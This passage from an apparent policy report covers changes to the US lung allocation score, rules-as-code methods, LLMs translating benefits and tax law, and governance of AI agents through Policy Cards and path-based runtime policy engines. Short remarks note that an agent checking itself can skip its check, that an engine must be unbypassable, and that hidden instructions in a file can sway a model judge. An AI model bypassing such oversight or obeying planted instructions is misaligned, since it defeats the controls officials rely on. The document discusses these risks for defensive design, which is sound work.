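The curve gives most of its points to people who can accept almost no donors. A type O patient is incompatible with about half of donors, which officially earned 0.455 points, the most for any blood type. A goal with a published weight of 5 per cent could therefore add less than half a point to a candidate's total.

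The simulations did not reveal the problem because they mistakenly allowed patients to receive lungs of incompatible blood types. Valapour and colleagues had therefore predicted that type O patients' share of transplants would rise from 45.6 to about 51 per cent, but it fell in the first three months. Medical Xpress (2024) reported the network's estimate that type O patients had received about 35 fewer transplants than expected in that time. Researchers at the University of Colorado calculated that the error had probably deprived them of 138 transplants.

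On 27 September 2023 the network raised the points for type O from 0.455 to 5, according to OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023). It changed only the rating scale and kept the weight for blood type at 5 per cent. Type O patients received 11.6 per cent more transplants in the following three months, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*, but they are still at some disadvantage. In its October 2025 minutes (OPTN, 2025), the committee noted that a higher weight for blood type would reduce the gap but not close it, and that a better rating scale could reduce it further.

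Lungs also travelled much farther. The median distance between the donor hospital and the transplant programme was 193 nautical miles just before the new score, 379 in the last three months before the blood type correction, and 417 in the three months after it.

### Out-of-sequence offers and the emergency decision

A procurement organisation is supposed to offer a lung to candidates in the order of the computer's list. If it skips candidates, the network calls this allocation out of sequence. A coordinator may have a practical reason, such as expecting the programmes at the top of the list to refuse the lung while it deteriorates. But skipped patients lose the priority that the published score gave them.

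In October 2025 HRSA documented a rise in out-of-sequence offers that had coincided with the 2023 score. The rise was possibly because the score had made placement too complicated, with many distant programmes near the top of each list, but the timing alone can't establish that. The network's reviewers already compared the order of offers with the list for every donor whose organ reached a patient, so an agency that found many violations could either enforce the rule more strictly or change it.

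The lung committee preferred enforcement. It wanted closer monitoring of organisations that often skipped the list, and it opposed any change to the score likely to increase deaths among waiting patients (OPTN, 2025, minutes of 30 October). It also examined new distance scales, including one that reduced the number of transplant centres among the top 25 places on a typical list from 16 to 14 and shortened travel by about 100 nautical miles. Under this option, overall waiting-list deaths remained stable up to an efficiency weight of about 18 per cent (OPTN, 2025, minutes of 17 November).

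Three days later the board used its emergency powers to raise the weight of placement efficiency from 10 to 15 per cent. It reduced every other weight in proportion and replaced the two old distance scales with one new scale. The OPTN (2026) minutes describe the decision as a response to a directive from HRSA. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient group, says the committee had voted unanimously against the change.

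The new score took effect on 7 May 2026. The board's resolution, in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), required public comment within six months of that date, and comments closed on 3 July 2026. Under the resolution, the change expires after twelve months, in early May 2027, unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it first. An expiry date is a useful safeguard for a rule made in a hurry because the people who want to keep the rule have to defend it again.

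### Two candidates under the old and new scores

Applying the official formulas to two candidates shows how the change affects their ranking. Suppose candidate X is 40 nautical miles from the donor and has 40 points before distance is counted. Candidate Y is 800 nautical miles away and has 45, perhaps because she is more urgently ill.

Under the old score, X gets 4.99 points for travel costs and 5 for other benefits of proximity, which brings her total to 49.99. Y gets 3.96 and 3.73, for a total of 52.69, so Y receives the first offer.

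Under the new score, all points other than those for distance shrink by a factor of 85/90, so X's 40 become 37.78 and Y's 45 become 42.5. At a distance d of up to 50 miles, the new scale gives

15 × (1 − 0.02 × d/50)

which is 14.76 points for X. Between 400 and 1,000 miles it gives

15 × (0.85 − 0.6 × (d − 400)/600)

which is 6.75 points for Y. X now has 52.54 and Y has 49.25, so the offer goes to X. The difference between their distance points has grown from 2.30 to 8.01.

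The announcement listed the new weight first, but the new scale does more of the work. The next table applies each change separately.

| Version of the score | X | Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weight, old scale | 49.99 | 52.69 | Y by 2.70 |
| New weight, old scale | 52.76 | 54.03 | Y by 1.27 |
| Old weight, new scale | 49.84 | 49.50 | X by 0.34 |
| New weight, new scale | 52.54 | 49.25 | X by 3.29 |

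Changing the scale puts X ahead even with the weight still at 10 per cent, whereas raising the weight to 15 per cent alone would have left Y in front. The two scales are almost identical at 400 miles, where the old one gives 84 per cent of the available distance points and the new one gives 85. At 1,000 miles, the old scale gives 72 per cent and the new one only 25. Someone who read only the table of weights would expect distance to matter one and a half times as much as before, but for these two candidates it matters more than three times as much.

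### Evidence and objections since the change

A study by researchers at Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University supports the concern about distant patients. Using national data, they ranked 3,917 adult candidates at 61 transplant centres under both versions of the score. Cleveland Clinic's *New Analysis Finds Geographical Differences in Access to Donor Lungs, Transplants* (2026) reports that 23.9 per cent of candidates in the top ten under the old version fell out of it under the new one. After adjusting for distance, centres in the West already had about 30 per cent fewer donors effectively available than centres in the Midwest, and the new score widened the regional gaps. It also moved type O patients further down than others. Because the rankings are modelled, they can't show how many people will die or receive a transplant.

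In a letter of opposition signed by seventeen patient groups, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) argued that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs had "largely resolved itself" before the new score took effect. The foundation also says that early modelling pointed to more deaths among high-risk patients who are hard to match. That is compatible with the committee's finding of stable deaths overall, since deaths could rise in one group and fall in another.

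Clinicians raised more specific objections in the public comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. Two directors of the lung programme at Tampa General Hospital pointed out that programmes unwilling to travel can already filter out distant offers, so a national penalty for distance mainly hurts patients whose programmes are willing to travel. Another commenter, Neeraj Sinha, said that a change that took almost six months to implement was hardly an emergency. LifeLink of Florida, a procurement organisation, supported the aim of easier placement and favoured removing unnecessary barriers and preventing avoidable waste of organs. OPTN expects the new score to reduce out-of-sequence offers but not eliminate them.

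It will be difficult to tell whether the new score has worked. If such offers were already falling because of closer scrutiny, a simple comparison of the years before and after May 2026 would overstate the score's effect. The network's evaluation plan therefore treats August 2025 to May 2026 as a separate period of "increased AOOS awareness" (AOOS stands for allocation out of sequence). According to OPTN (2026) minutes, staff were still developing dashboards in June 2026 that would show these offers for each organ. A board member had asked for the dashboards to judge the emergency change.

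### What published weights make contestable

Under the old boundaries, it took a specialist study to find that proximity counted for about 81 per cent. With the score, patients and doctors could see that type O patients had gone from 5 points to 4.72, and could argue about who should lose points for greater efficiency. Sinha suggested taking the points only from children, by lowering their bonus from 20 to 15, and claimed that no adult could overcome even 15 points.

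Anyone can test that claim with the published formulas, and it is wrong. Under the 2023 score, an adult expected to live one week gets 23.4 points for urgency, while a 17-year-old expected to survive the year gets almost none. If they are otherwise equal, the adult already ranks first despite the 17-year-old's 20-point bonus. Some children would therefore lose their place under Sinha's proposal, which is a reason to simulate it before adopting it. But the two sides now disagree about a specific number whose effects both can calculate.

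The weights show less about the quality of the facts used in the score. A quarter of the 2023 score depends on predicted survival after transplant. Miller and Alcorn report a C-statistic of 59.3 per cent for the five-year model, which means it correctly ranks two patients with different outcomes about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing. The committee knew this and decided that a weak prediction of long-term benefit was better than none, but a reader who sees only "25 per cent" cannot tell how weak the prediction is.

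Distance is also a crude measure of efficiency, since a short journey with no available aircraft can be harder than a long one. The committee considered more precise estimates of travel costs but chose straight-line distance because those estimates tended to depend on live or proprietary data that outsiders could not inspect. It gave up some accuracy about efficiency for transparency, and the table of weights does not show that tradeoff.

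An agency that publishes a weighted rule should therefore also publish its rating scales and some worked cases. The lung committee did this well in 2020, when the network put a tool online that let anyone change the weights and see how sample rankings changed. A benefits office could do the same with anonymised past claims. It could also state each exchange rate in plain terms. For candidates X and Y, the statement would be that 760 extra nautical miles used to offset a 2.3-point lead on everything else, and now offset an 8.5-point lead.

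## Writing the rule so that a machine can apply it

After an office has settled a conflict between values, a programmer still has to turn the decision into instructions software can follow. Some norms translate almost word for word. A program can use facts the office already holds to test a deadline (14 days' notice), a threshold (savings under £6,000) or a required record (the name of the deciding official). It can't test for "reasonable", "proportionate" or "undue hardship" in the same way, because somebody has to work out what those words require in each case.

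Legal scholars call this the difference between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour is a rule because the legislature fixed its content in advance, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard because a court decides after an accident what care was required. Rules take little effort to apply and their outcomes are easy to predict, but they give bad results in cases nobody foresaw. Standards can fit an unusual case, but decisions take longer and are harder to predict.

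The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1961 that even rules have what he called open texture. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a family car, but it may or may not cover a bicycle or a child's electric car, and no drafter can foresee every object. Deadlines have the same problem. If an office must send notice 14 days before a suspension, the count could start when the software creates the letter, when the post office collects it or when it reaches the tenant. The program must use one of these dates, and the choice can shorten the tenant's notice by several days.

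*Le Nozze di Giustizia* (Joosten and Montoya García, 2024) uses a traffic rule to show where judgment enters. Anyone driving in an industrial area while it rains may go no faster than 35 kilometres per hour. In logical notation this is (P ∧ Q) → R, where P means driving in an industrial area, Q means that it is raining and R means a speed of 35 or less. A satellite position can settle P and a speedometer can settle R, but someone has to decide whether a fine mist counts as rain. The logic then gives an exact verdict from these inputs, but it doesn't test whether the inputs are right, so a program that counts mist as rain will fine drivers consistently and perhaps wrongly.

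Joosten and Montoya García also think that software should have no discretionary powers. An official with discretion must consider each case, and a program that applies the patterns in her past decisions does not. Lawyers call this failure fettering. The objection is strong against a program that refuses claims by itself, but weaker against a check that can only hold an action back, because a person still considers the case.

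### Four methods

| Method | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation written as code | Facts about a household, and a date | An entitlement or an amount | The programmer misreads or omits a provision |
| Logic with exceptions | Facts, rules and an order of priority among the rules | A conclusion and the rule that produced it | An exception is missing, or the program takes an unrecorded fact to be false |
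| Policy language | Who wants to do what to which record, and in what circumstances | Permit or deny | The request leaves out the fact that matters |
| Model judge | A written standard and a case file | A verdict with reasons | The verdict changes with the wording, or text in the file sways the model |

Writing legislation as code, often called "rules as code", suits taxes and benefits because so much of that law is arithmetic. OpenFisca, a free platform that began in France, stores each benefit as a formula and each amount with the dates when it applied, so it can recalculate a family's entitlement for an earlier year. Catala, a programming language designed for statutes, lets a lawyer and a programmer put each piece of code beside the article it implements. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), a Catala calculation returns a value if the law determines one, a conflict if two provisions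 contradict each other, and an empty result if no provision applies. A conflict or an empty result means that the statute needs interpreting, so a check should escalate both.

Encoding a statute can expose errors in older software. When researchers wrote the rules for French family benefits in Catala, they found a mistake in an existing program. *Closing the Loop* says that program was the benefit agency's own, but Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, says it was OpenFisca.

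The people who encode laws also make mistakes, or at least choices. Bae cites a study in which legally trained coders of the Australian Copyright Act produced different results unless they first agreed on the key terms. His own work tests whether Korean companies counted as small or medium-sized. A reform in force from 2015 changed the size test, but a transitional provision let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. The provision is in the addenda to the decree, where a programmer could easily miss it. Bae compared his code's results with 10,901 annual statements by listed companies about their own status. Adding the provision raised agreement from 83–86 per cent to 89–90 per cent. A benefits office could miss a similar provision whenever a reform protects existing claimants for a few years.

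Logics with exceptions, which computer scientists call defeasible, follow the way lawyers draft, with a general rule that a more specific one can defeat. Suppose the Dutch benefits law of 2014 had contained these three rules, each of which defeats the one before:

1. A parent who made a mistake repays the whole benefit.
2. If the overpayment is under €500, the parent repays only the overpayment.
3. If the mistake was deliberate, the parent repays the whole benefit.

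A parent who received €12,000, including €200 too much, would owe €12,000 under rule 1, but rule 2 overrides it and reduces the debt to €200. Rule 3 would restore the full debt if the file recorded that the mistake was deliberate. Many programs of this kind assume that whatever the file does not record is false. Here that assumption protects the parent, because the program treats the mistake as unintentional unless the file says otherwise, but it would harm her if she were in hardship and the file did not record it.

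Language models can misapply such structure when they read the rules as ordinary text. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared eight models with a formal rule engine on eligibility rules. On the English-language requirement for British citizenship, which can be met in several ways, all the frontier models tested scored 100 per cent, while the smaller GPT-5-nano scored 48.8 per cent. That requirement has only two levels of logic, so a perfect score is weak evidence that a model can handle long chains of exceptions.

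Policy languages come from computer security, where they control who may open or change a file. Each request specifies a person or program, an action, a record and some circumstances, and the software compares it with the written policies. In Cedar, a language developed by Amazon, a request fails unless some policy permits it, and a single "forbid" policy overrides any number of "permit" policies. This suits a rule such as "the agent may read files only from its own district". But the software considers only the facts in the request, so no policy can take into account that the agent has just read a confidential file unless the request includes that fact.

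A model judge is a language model that decides whether an action or text meets a written standard. To check whether a debt recovery is proportionate, the office would give the model its definition of "proportionate", a few decided cases and the claimant's file. It would ask the model for a verdict of "conforms", "does not conform" or "undetermined", and for the facts the model relied on. The model can consider facts that a standard form does not record. But it can also give different verdicts on the same file, or follow an instruction hidden in an uploaded document, so an office should measure the model's error rate before relying on it.

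A system can combine a language model with ordinary rules. In one design from *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), the model reads a person's words and fills in fields, choosing each value from a closed list. If it enters a value that is not on the list, the program refuses the request and names the field. Otherwise, ordinary rules make the decision from those fields. The model can still pick the wrong value from the list, but an official can see which value it picked and correct it without having to dispute a paragraph of reasoning.

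### Language models as translators of law

Writing rules by hand is slow, so researchers have tested whether language models can write them. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, published by Georgetown University in March 2025, describes experiments on two American programmes, SNAP (food assistance) and Medicaid (health coverage for people on low incomes).

In one experiment, the researchers wrote a template of SNAP rules with blanks for the values and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to fill it in for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. From memory, the model got every income and asset limit wrong, although it did well on requirements that are the same nationwide. When the researchers also supplied passages retrieved from the state manuals, it got all but a few items right. One of the errors was how long Georgia approves a claim for. The document collection lacked the relevant Georgia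 text, but the model answered anyway.

Another experiment asked GPT-4o for a complete program to decide who must register for work under Georgia's SNAP rules. The researchers tried three ways of asking:

- With a short request, the model wrote a program that crashed because it relied on a person's school status without ever asking for it.
- Detailed instructions gave the best program, but it was only partly correct, and it had thresholds buried in the code where a later change in policy could easily miss them.
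- Working in stages, from a summary to an outline to the code, gave a program that did not run. The summary left out exemptions for people aged 51 to 59 who were unfit for work or caring for a young child. The outline then exempted every carer, including those the policy did not cover.

Mistakes like those in the staged version could have wrongly burdened some claimants and wrongly excused others. The experiment covered one rule in one state, and the researchers judged the programs by reading them, without test cases from policy experts.

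Newer models are far better, at least on tax. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn American tax forms and their instructions into code. In two of the methods, the models then ran the code on sample returns with known answers and corrected it. One, self-debugging, revises the program using the results. The other, the researchers' own method, also called Law&Order, rewrites only the functions for the form cells that came out wrong. Accountants independently wrote the final test returns, which the models never saw while writing or correcting the code. The table gives the share of returns that were entirely correct.

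| Model | No code, model works out the return | Code written once | Self-debugging | Law&Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Testing and correcting the code helped every model here except the smallest. The researchers' method was no better than ordinary self-debugging for these four models, but much better for GPT-5.5. One of the researchers, Yoshiki Takashima, works at the company Pramaana Labs. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, 2026) also found that first translating the rules into a logic program made answers more accurate and reduced the estimated cost of errors.

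Benefits law may be harder to encode than tax forms. Han and colleagues chose tax forms partly because their instructions need much less interpretation than a statute. The forms also came with sample returns showing the right answer for every cell, which a benefits office may not have. The office could test a program against its own past decisions, but those may contain the error it needs to find. Norway's welfare agency applied the wrong law to people who travelled abroad, and a program tested against its decisions would have scored well by repeating the mistake.

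Bae warns of a similar problem when the person who grades the code reads the law the same way as the person who wrote the code. He recommends comparing the code with records that neither of them produced. In the 189 cases where two readings of a disputed provision gave different answers, the disclosures he used matched his own reading 130 times, which supports that reading but doesn't prove it correct. But records show only what people did, as the Norwegian case illustrates, so an office also needs a lawyer's reading of the statute.

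### Policy Cards

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes that each AI agent come with a file specifying which actions the agent may take. Code that calculates an entitlement does not specify this. Mavračić works at Symbiotic Dynamics Ltd, which hosts the code for Policy Cards, and so has a commercial interest in the idea, though the format is free for anyone to use.

A Policy Card is a structured text file with ten required sections. They include the card's version and owner, the setting where it applies, the laws behind it, the rules, the facts to log and the procedure for changing it. Each rule names an actor, an action, the thing acted on, a condition and one of three effects: allow, deny or require escalation. A rule can also list the evidence the agent must record. An exception needs a named approver, a reason and an expiry date.

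One example card governs a bank's payment agent. These are its main rules, slightly shortened:

| Effect | Condition |
|---|---|
| Allow | Identity check passed, risk score below 0.70, trusted device, no sanctions match, payee already known, and amount at most 2,000 |
| Require escalation | Risk score of 0.70 or more, untrusted device, location mismatch, possible sanctions match, or a new payee and an amount of at least 1,000 |
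| Deny | Identity check not passed, sanctions match, suspected money-laundering account, or signs of tampering |

Suppose a customer with a low risk score and a trusted device wants to send 500 to a new payee. The "allow" rule doesn't apply because the payee is new, the escalation rule doesn't apply because the amount is under 1,000, and nothing in the "deny" row applies, so none of the three rules covers this payment. A payment with a high risk score and a sanctions match meets the conditions for both escalation and denial. A card needs a default for cases like the first and an order of precedence for cases like the second.

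A separate program, the validator, checks each card before use. It can detect a missing section, an effect that is not one of the three, or an end date before the start date. These checks are useful, but they cover only form, so a card that suspended benefits without notice could pass them all.

Mavračić suggests settling conflicts between values with priority tags, so that an ethical duty marked "high" overrides a performance target. This is the coping strategy of favouring one value, and it works when only one side is marked "high". If prompt payment and accuracy both are, someone still has to choose between them. The card would at least record the choice and its owner, and an auditor could compare two versions to see what changed. Compliance staff write the rules and engineers only have to make the agent follow them, which is a sensible division of labour.

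The paper gives example cards but no measurements of whether agents obey them. Whether they obey depends on what applies the card. Mavračić envisages both agents that check their own actions against their cards and separate software that intercepts those actions. An agent that checks itself can skip the check or misread the card.

### Policies on paths

A card's rules mostly apply to one action at a time, but an agent can do harm through a series of permitted steps. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to email an outside company, but doing one after the other may leak the file. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) therefore evaluate each proposed action together with the steps that led to it. They have ties to Kyvvu B.V., a Dutch company whose product is their example of a working system. The paper reports no experiments.

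Each policy j is a function with four inputs:

πⱼ(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A policy here is a function that gives the probability that an agent's proposed action would violate the policy. It has four inputs: A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and version; P is the path, meaning the steps the agent has taken so far; s\* is the proposed next action; and Σ is the state of the organisation, such as which agents have opened which kinds of data. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only A and the type of action. Written instructions to the agent do not count as a policy in this sense, because they make a violation less likely without preventing it.

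One of the paper's policies covers leaks. When the agent proposes to send data outside the organisation, the policy returns the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, divided by the scale's maximum. The result is 0.6 if the most sensitive file the agent has read is rated 3 on a scale of 5, and 0 if it has read nothing sensitive. Another policy returns 1 if a high-risk agent proposes an external action and the path contains no human approval.

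Software called a policy engine combines the results:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If the leak policy gives 0.6 and a policy on overlong tasks gives 0.2, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.68. The engine compares this with the organisation's thresholds and lets the action proceed, pauses it for a correction or human approval, or blocks it. The engine can prevent violations only if it runs before each action and the agent cannot bypass it.

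Combining scores this way means that many minor concerns can stop an action that no single policy would stop. Ten policies that each return 0.1, for example, produce a total of 0.65. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend running new policies for a while without enforcing them. The formula also treats the policies as independent, so it can count the same concern twice. Two policies that each return 0.5 because of the same email produce a total of 0.75.

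The scores aren't yet real probabilities. A score of 0.7 should mean that about 70 of every 100 actions with that score are violations, and checking this would require many records that people have labelled as violations or not. Kyvvu's product uses its scores as measures of severity instead.

Kaptein and colleagues want an organisation to get as much useful work as possible from its agents while keeping the expected number of violations within a budget. A company might reasonably accept a small risk of breaking an internal rule to get work done faster, but a benefits office can't take that risk with a tenant's legal right to notice. The office can write its notice policy to return 1 whenever notice is missing, which makes the combined score 1 whatever the other policies return. If the office always blocks actions that score 1, its agents can't trade the tenant's right for faster work.

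Policies must be deterministic in this design, so that the same inputs always give the same score and an auditor can reproduce any decision. A model used as a judge may not meet that condition. Kaptein and colleagues would treat a call to such a model as another step in the path and record its answer, which the deterministic policies can then use.

### One rule and two claimants

Suppose a benefits office lets an agent suspend a payment only if the evidence against the claimant is under 30 days old, the office sent notice at least 14 days earlier, and the file records no hardship. Otherwise the agent must escalate the case.

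```
when the agent proposes to suspend a payment:
    if  evidence_age_in_days < 30
    and days_since_notice >= 14
    and hardship_recorded = no
    then allow the suspension
    else escalate to an officer and list the conditions that failed
```

The agent proposes to suspend two claimants on the same day.

| | Claimant A | Claimant B |
|---|---|---|
| Age of evidence | 20 days | 20 days |
| Time since notice | 10 days | 16 days |
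| Hardship box in the file | Empty | Empty |
| Actual situation | Has savings and can manage | Will be evicted if the rent is late |
| Result | Escalate | Allow |

Claimant B told the office about the eviction by phone, but the call handler typed it into the call notes and left the hardship box empty. The program applied the rule correctly and stopped her rent money, while an officer will review the case of claimant A, who could have managed without the money. An audit of the same fields would find no error in either decision.

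The rule treats missing information in opposite ways. If the date of the notice is missing, the program can't confirm that 14 days have passed, so it escalates the case. If information about hardship is missing, the program assumes there is none and allows the suspension. The office may never have chosen this difference, which follows from the words "records no hardship".

A better third condition would require an officer to have asked about hardship since the notice went out and recorded the answer "none". Claimant B's case would then escalate. The change takes staff time, and some claimants will not answer. A language model could help by searching letters and call notes for signs of hardship. It should be able to add warnings but not clear them, because wrongly clearing one could lead to a claimant losing her home, while wrongly adding one would take up only a few minutes of an officer's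 time.

The two time limits also interact. If the office sends notice 16 days after gathering its evidence, the evidence will be 30 days old when the notice period ends, and the agent will have to escalate. To use the automatic route, the office must send notice within 15 days. Staff under pressure might meet that deadline by sending notices before anyone has properly read the evidence.

On a Policy Card, the rule would be one "allow" entry with the three conditions and one "require escalation" entry for everything else. The program would probably take the notice date from the case file, where the agent may have written it. A policy on paths could instead check the log for the step that sent the notice, which is harder to fake. If another agent sent the notice, the engine would have to find that step in the organisation's shared state. Both designs depend on what the office has recorded,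 so neither would help claimant B unless someone also changed the third condition.

### When every action passes but a group loses

Hardship may also go unrecorded more often in some groups than in others. Suppose the agent proposes to suspend 100 claimants in each of two districts, all with recent evidence and proper notice, and 20 in each district are in hardship. Staff have recorded 16 of the 20 in the north but only 4 in the south, where fewer claimants speak the official language. The agent suspends 84 people in the north, including 4 in hardship, and 96 in the south, including 16 in hardship. All 180 suspensions satisfy the rule, but claimants in hardship in the south are four times as likely to be suspended as those in the north.

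de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, analyse the same problem in bank lending. All three work at the AI laboratory of Santander, a bank that would have to answer to regulators for such systems, and they acknowledge that an institution testing its own controls has an incentive to find that they work.

Their argument starts with two groups of applicants who are equally creditworthy. The bank has less information about one group, perhaps because its members have borrowed little before, so its estimates for them are less certain. Each lending program lowers an applicant's score in proportion to the uncertainty:

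cautious score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty

Two applicants each have an estimate of 0.60, and λ, the program's aversion to uncertainty, is 0.3. The uncertainty is 0.30 for the applicant with a long record and 0.65 for the one with a short record, so their cautious scores are 0.51 and 0.405. With a pass mark of 0.45, the program approves the first and refuses the second. The local check tests only whether applicants with the same cautious score get the same decision. They always do, so every program passes the check on every decision, even though the two groups' approval rates differ.

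The researchers also simulated 200 such programs over 400 steps. The gap in approval rates grew from 0.05 to 0.41 without any violation of the local check. When a monitor tracked the gap and restricted the programs that contributed most to it, the gap stayed at about 0.05. The simulated programs were simple formulas designed to become more averse to uncertainty over time, and the monitor could measure the gap perfectly, so these figures don't estimate what happens in real banks. The proof that local checks can miss a group difference doesn't depend on those assumptions.

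That proof also applies to a benefits office because it concerns averages, not money. Claimants with irregular wages, frequent moves or foreign documents have less complete records, and a fraud model that treats uncertainty as risk will flag them more often. The simulated growth might also occur there if the office adjusted all its agents in response to the same overpayment figure.

Correcting a gap between groups takes more care in a benefits office than in a bank. A bank chooses how much risk to take, so it can narrow the gap by changing its lending policy. A benefits office owes each claimant whatever the law provides, and it can't refuse entitled people in the north to match the refusal rate in the south. It must also establish the facts of each case, whereas a lender can decline an application without doing so. When a batch audit finds a gap, the office should therefore look for the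 cause, such as missing interpreters, and reopen the affected cases.

An office could also use group figures in its runtime checks. The shared state in Kaptein and colleagues' design could hold a running count of suspensions by district, and a policy could pause further suspensions in any district where the rate rose too far above the others. That would limit the harm before the next quarterly audit. But two claimants with identical files could then be treated differently because of earlier suspensions in their districts, so the pause should trigger a review by an officer rather than decide either claim.

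## Adopting the rule: impact assessments, contracts and public registers

A rule written in code has no official force until someone with authority adopts it. A legislature can put it in a statute, or the head of an agency can impose it on staff. Governments have also created special instruments for AI, and the table compares five of them. In an impact assessment, an agency studies a system's likely effects before using it. A public register lists the systems that agencies use.

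| Instrument | What it tests | Who answers | What a failure triggers | Treatment of value conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Answers to a questionnaire about the system | A senior official in charge of the programme | A high score brings stricter duties | Adds up points, so less risk in one area can offset more in another |
| EU fundamental rights impact assessment | A written account of the risks to people | The public body using the system | Action by national regulators, once the duty applies | Requires a description of harms but sets no priorities |
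| US minimum practices for high-impact AI | Whether the agency tests, monitors and oversees the system | The agency and its chief AI officer | The agency must pause or stop the use | Sets minimums, which the officer can waive |
| US contract clause for language models | The model's answers and the supplier's efforts | The main contractor | The government can suspend the model | Puts accuracy first but also allows tests for "ideological content" |
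| Public register | Whether the agency has disclosed the system | The agency | Questions from outsiders | Can show who made the choice, if the entry includes it |

Few of these instruments contain a rule as exact as 14 days' notice. Most require an agency to look for risks, choose its own safeguards and have someone sign off on them.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as whether to pay a benefit. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the current version, which dates from May 2026 and has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it. Each answer earns points. The table gives the maximum for each area of risk and a possible score for the imagined benefits system.

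| Area of risk | Maximum | Benefits system |
|---|---|---|
| Project, including whom it serves | 22 | 11 |
| System | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 8 |
| Type of decision | 8 | 8 |
| Impact on rights, health, income and the environment | 52 | 27 |
| Data | 55 | 28 |
| Total | 169 | 90 |

The benefits system scores 90 out of 169, or 53 per cent, which puts it at Level III (high impact). Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25 per cent, Level II (moderate impact) covers 26 to 50 per cent, Level III covers 51 to 75 per cent, and Level IV (very high impact) covers anything above that.

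The department can also earn up to 77 points for consulting people and reducing risks. If it earns at least 80 per cent of them, the tool takes 15 per cent off the risk score. With 61 points, the department falls just short of that threshold and the system stays at Level III. A 62nd point would lower the risk score to 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, which is 45 per cent of the maximum, and move the system to Level II.

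The level determines many of the department's duties, and there are few at Level I. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps organise work on claims show a raw score of 30 and no requirement for peer review or public notice. Qualified experts must review any system at Level II or above, according to the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The kind of review and the extent of human involvement also change as the level rises. When first issued in 2019, the underlying directive let systems at Levels I and II decide cases without direct human involvement but required a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Under that version, the difference between a score of 61 and 62 could have determined whether a person made the final decision about each tenant's rent money.

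A good score on one value can therefore offset a bad score on another, in two ways. First, the risk points go into a single total. If the department cut its data score from 28 to 20 by using fewer sensitive records, the total would be 82, or 49 per cent, and the system would drop to Level II even though a wrongful suspension would hurt a tenant as much as before. Second, the department can choose where to earn its mitigation points. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77, so the department could score nothing for it and still earn 67, or 87 per cent, which is enough for the full deduction.

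The deduction for mitigation can move a system from Level III to Level II only if its raw score is below about 59 per cent. Some duties apply at every level, including testing, monitoring outcomes and giving people a way to challenge decisions. The Canadian scheme thus combines a weighted sum with minimum requirements that protect claimants from the worst trade-offs.

A more serious weakness is that a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. On mitigation questions, this denies the department credit for safeguards it can't confirm, but on risk questions, it gives a department that has never found out how its system affects disabled people a lower risk score than one that has looked and found a problem. Departments first complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when they know least, and use the result to guide the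 safeguards they build. They must complete it again before launch, which can correct the level, but by then they have already designed the system.

The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another senior official, answers for the assessment. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) sets the directive then in force beside a proposed revision. Under the older text, a breach could lead to any measure that the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee for government administration, considered appropriate and the Financial Administration Act allowed. The proposed revision added a duty to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrode the system, and to use the records to correct problems. These records may be more useful than the initial score because they show what happened to people rather than what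 officials expected.

### The European rights assessment

The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach. Article 27 obliges public bodies to assess the effect of most high-risk systems on fundamental rights before first using them. The high-risk category includes systems that help to decide who is entitled to public benefits. The assessment must describe:

- the process in which the body will use the system
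- how long and how often it will use it
- the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific harms they might suffer
- how people will oversee the system
- what the body will do if those harms occur, including how it will handle complaints

The body must then notify a national regulator of the results, and update the assessment when the facts change.

This assessment has no points, so a body can't offset a risk of eviction with good data security, but it has no pass mark either. Suppose an office writes that its fraud model may wrongly stop the rent money of 200 tenants a year, and that an officer will hear complaints within six weeks. Both statements belong in the assessment, but the list of contents doesn't determine whether six weeks is too long. Other law may do so, and a regulator or a tenant's lawyer could at least use the office's own estimate against it.

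The duty was due to start in August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed it. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include most of those used in public administration, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm VdA. ECNL, a legal centre for non-profit organisations, criticises the delay in *AI Omnibus* and predicts that suppliers will rush non-compliant systems to market before the new date.

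The amendments also affect what the rights assessment contains. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, reports that legislators kept the assessment despite pressure to weaken or remove it. However, bodies may now refer to their data protection assessments instead of repeating material. EDRi wants to monitor whether this narrows the rights assessment to data protection risks. The concern is reasonable, because a data protection assessment might examine thoroughly who can see a tenant's bank records but barely mention what happens if the office misreads them.

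### American minimum practices

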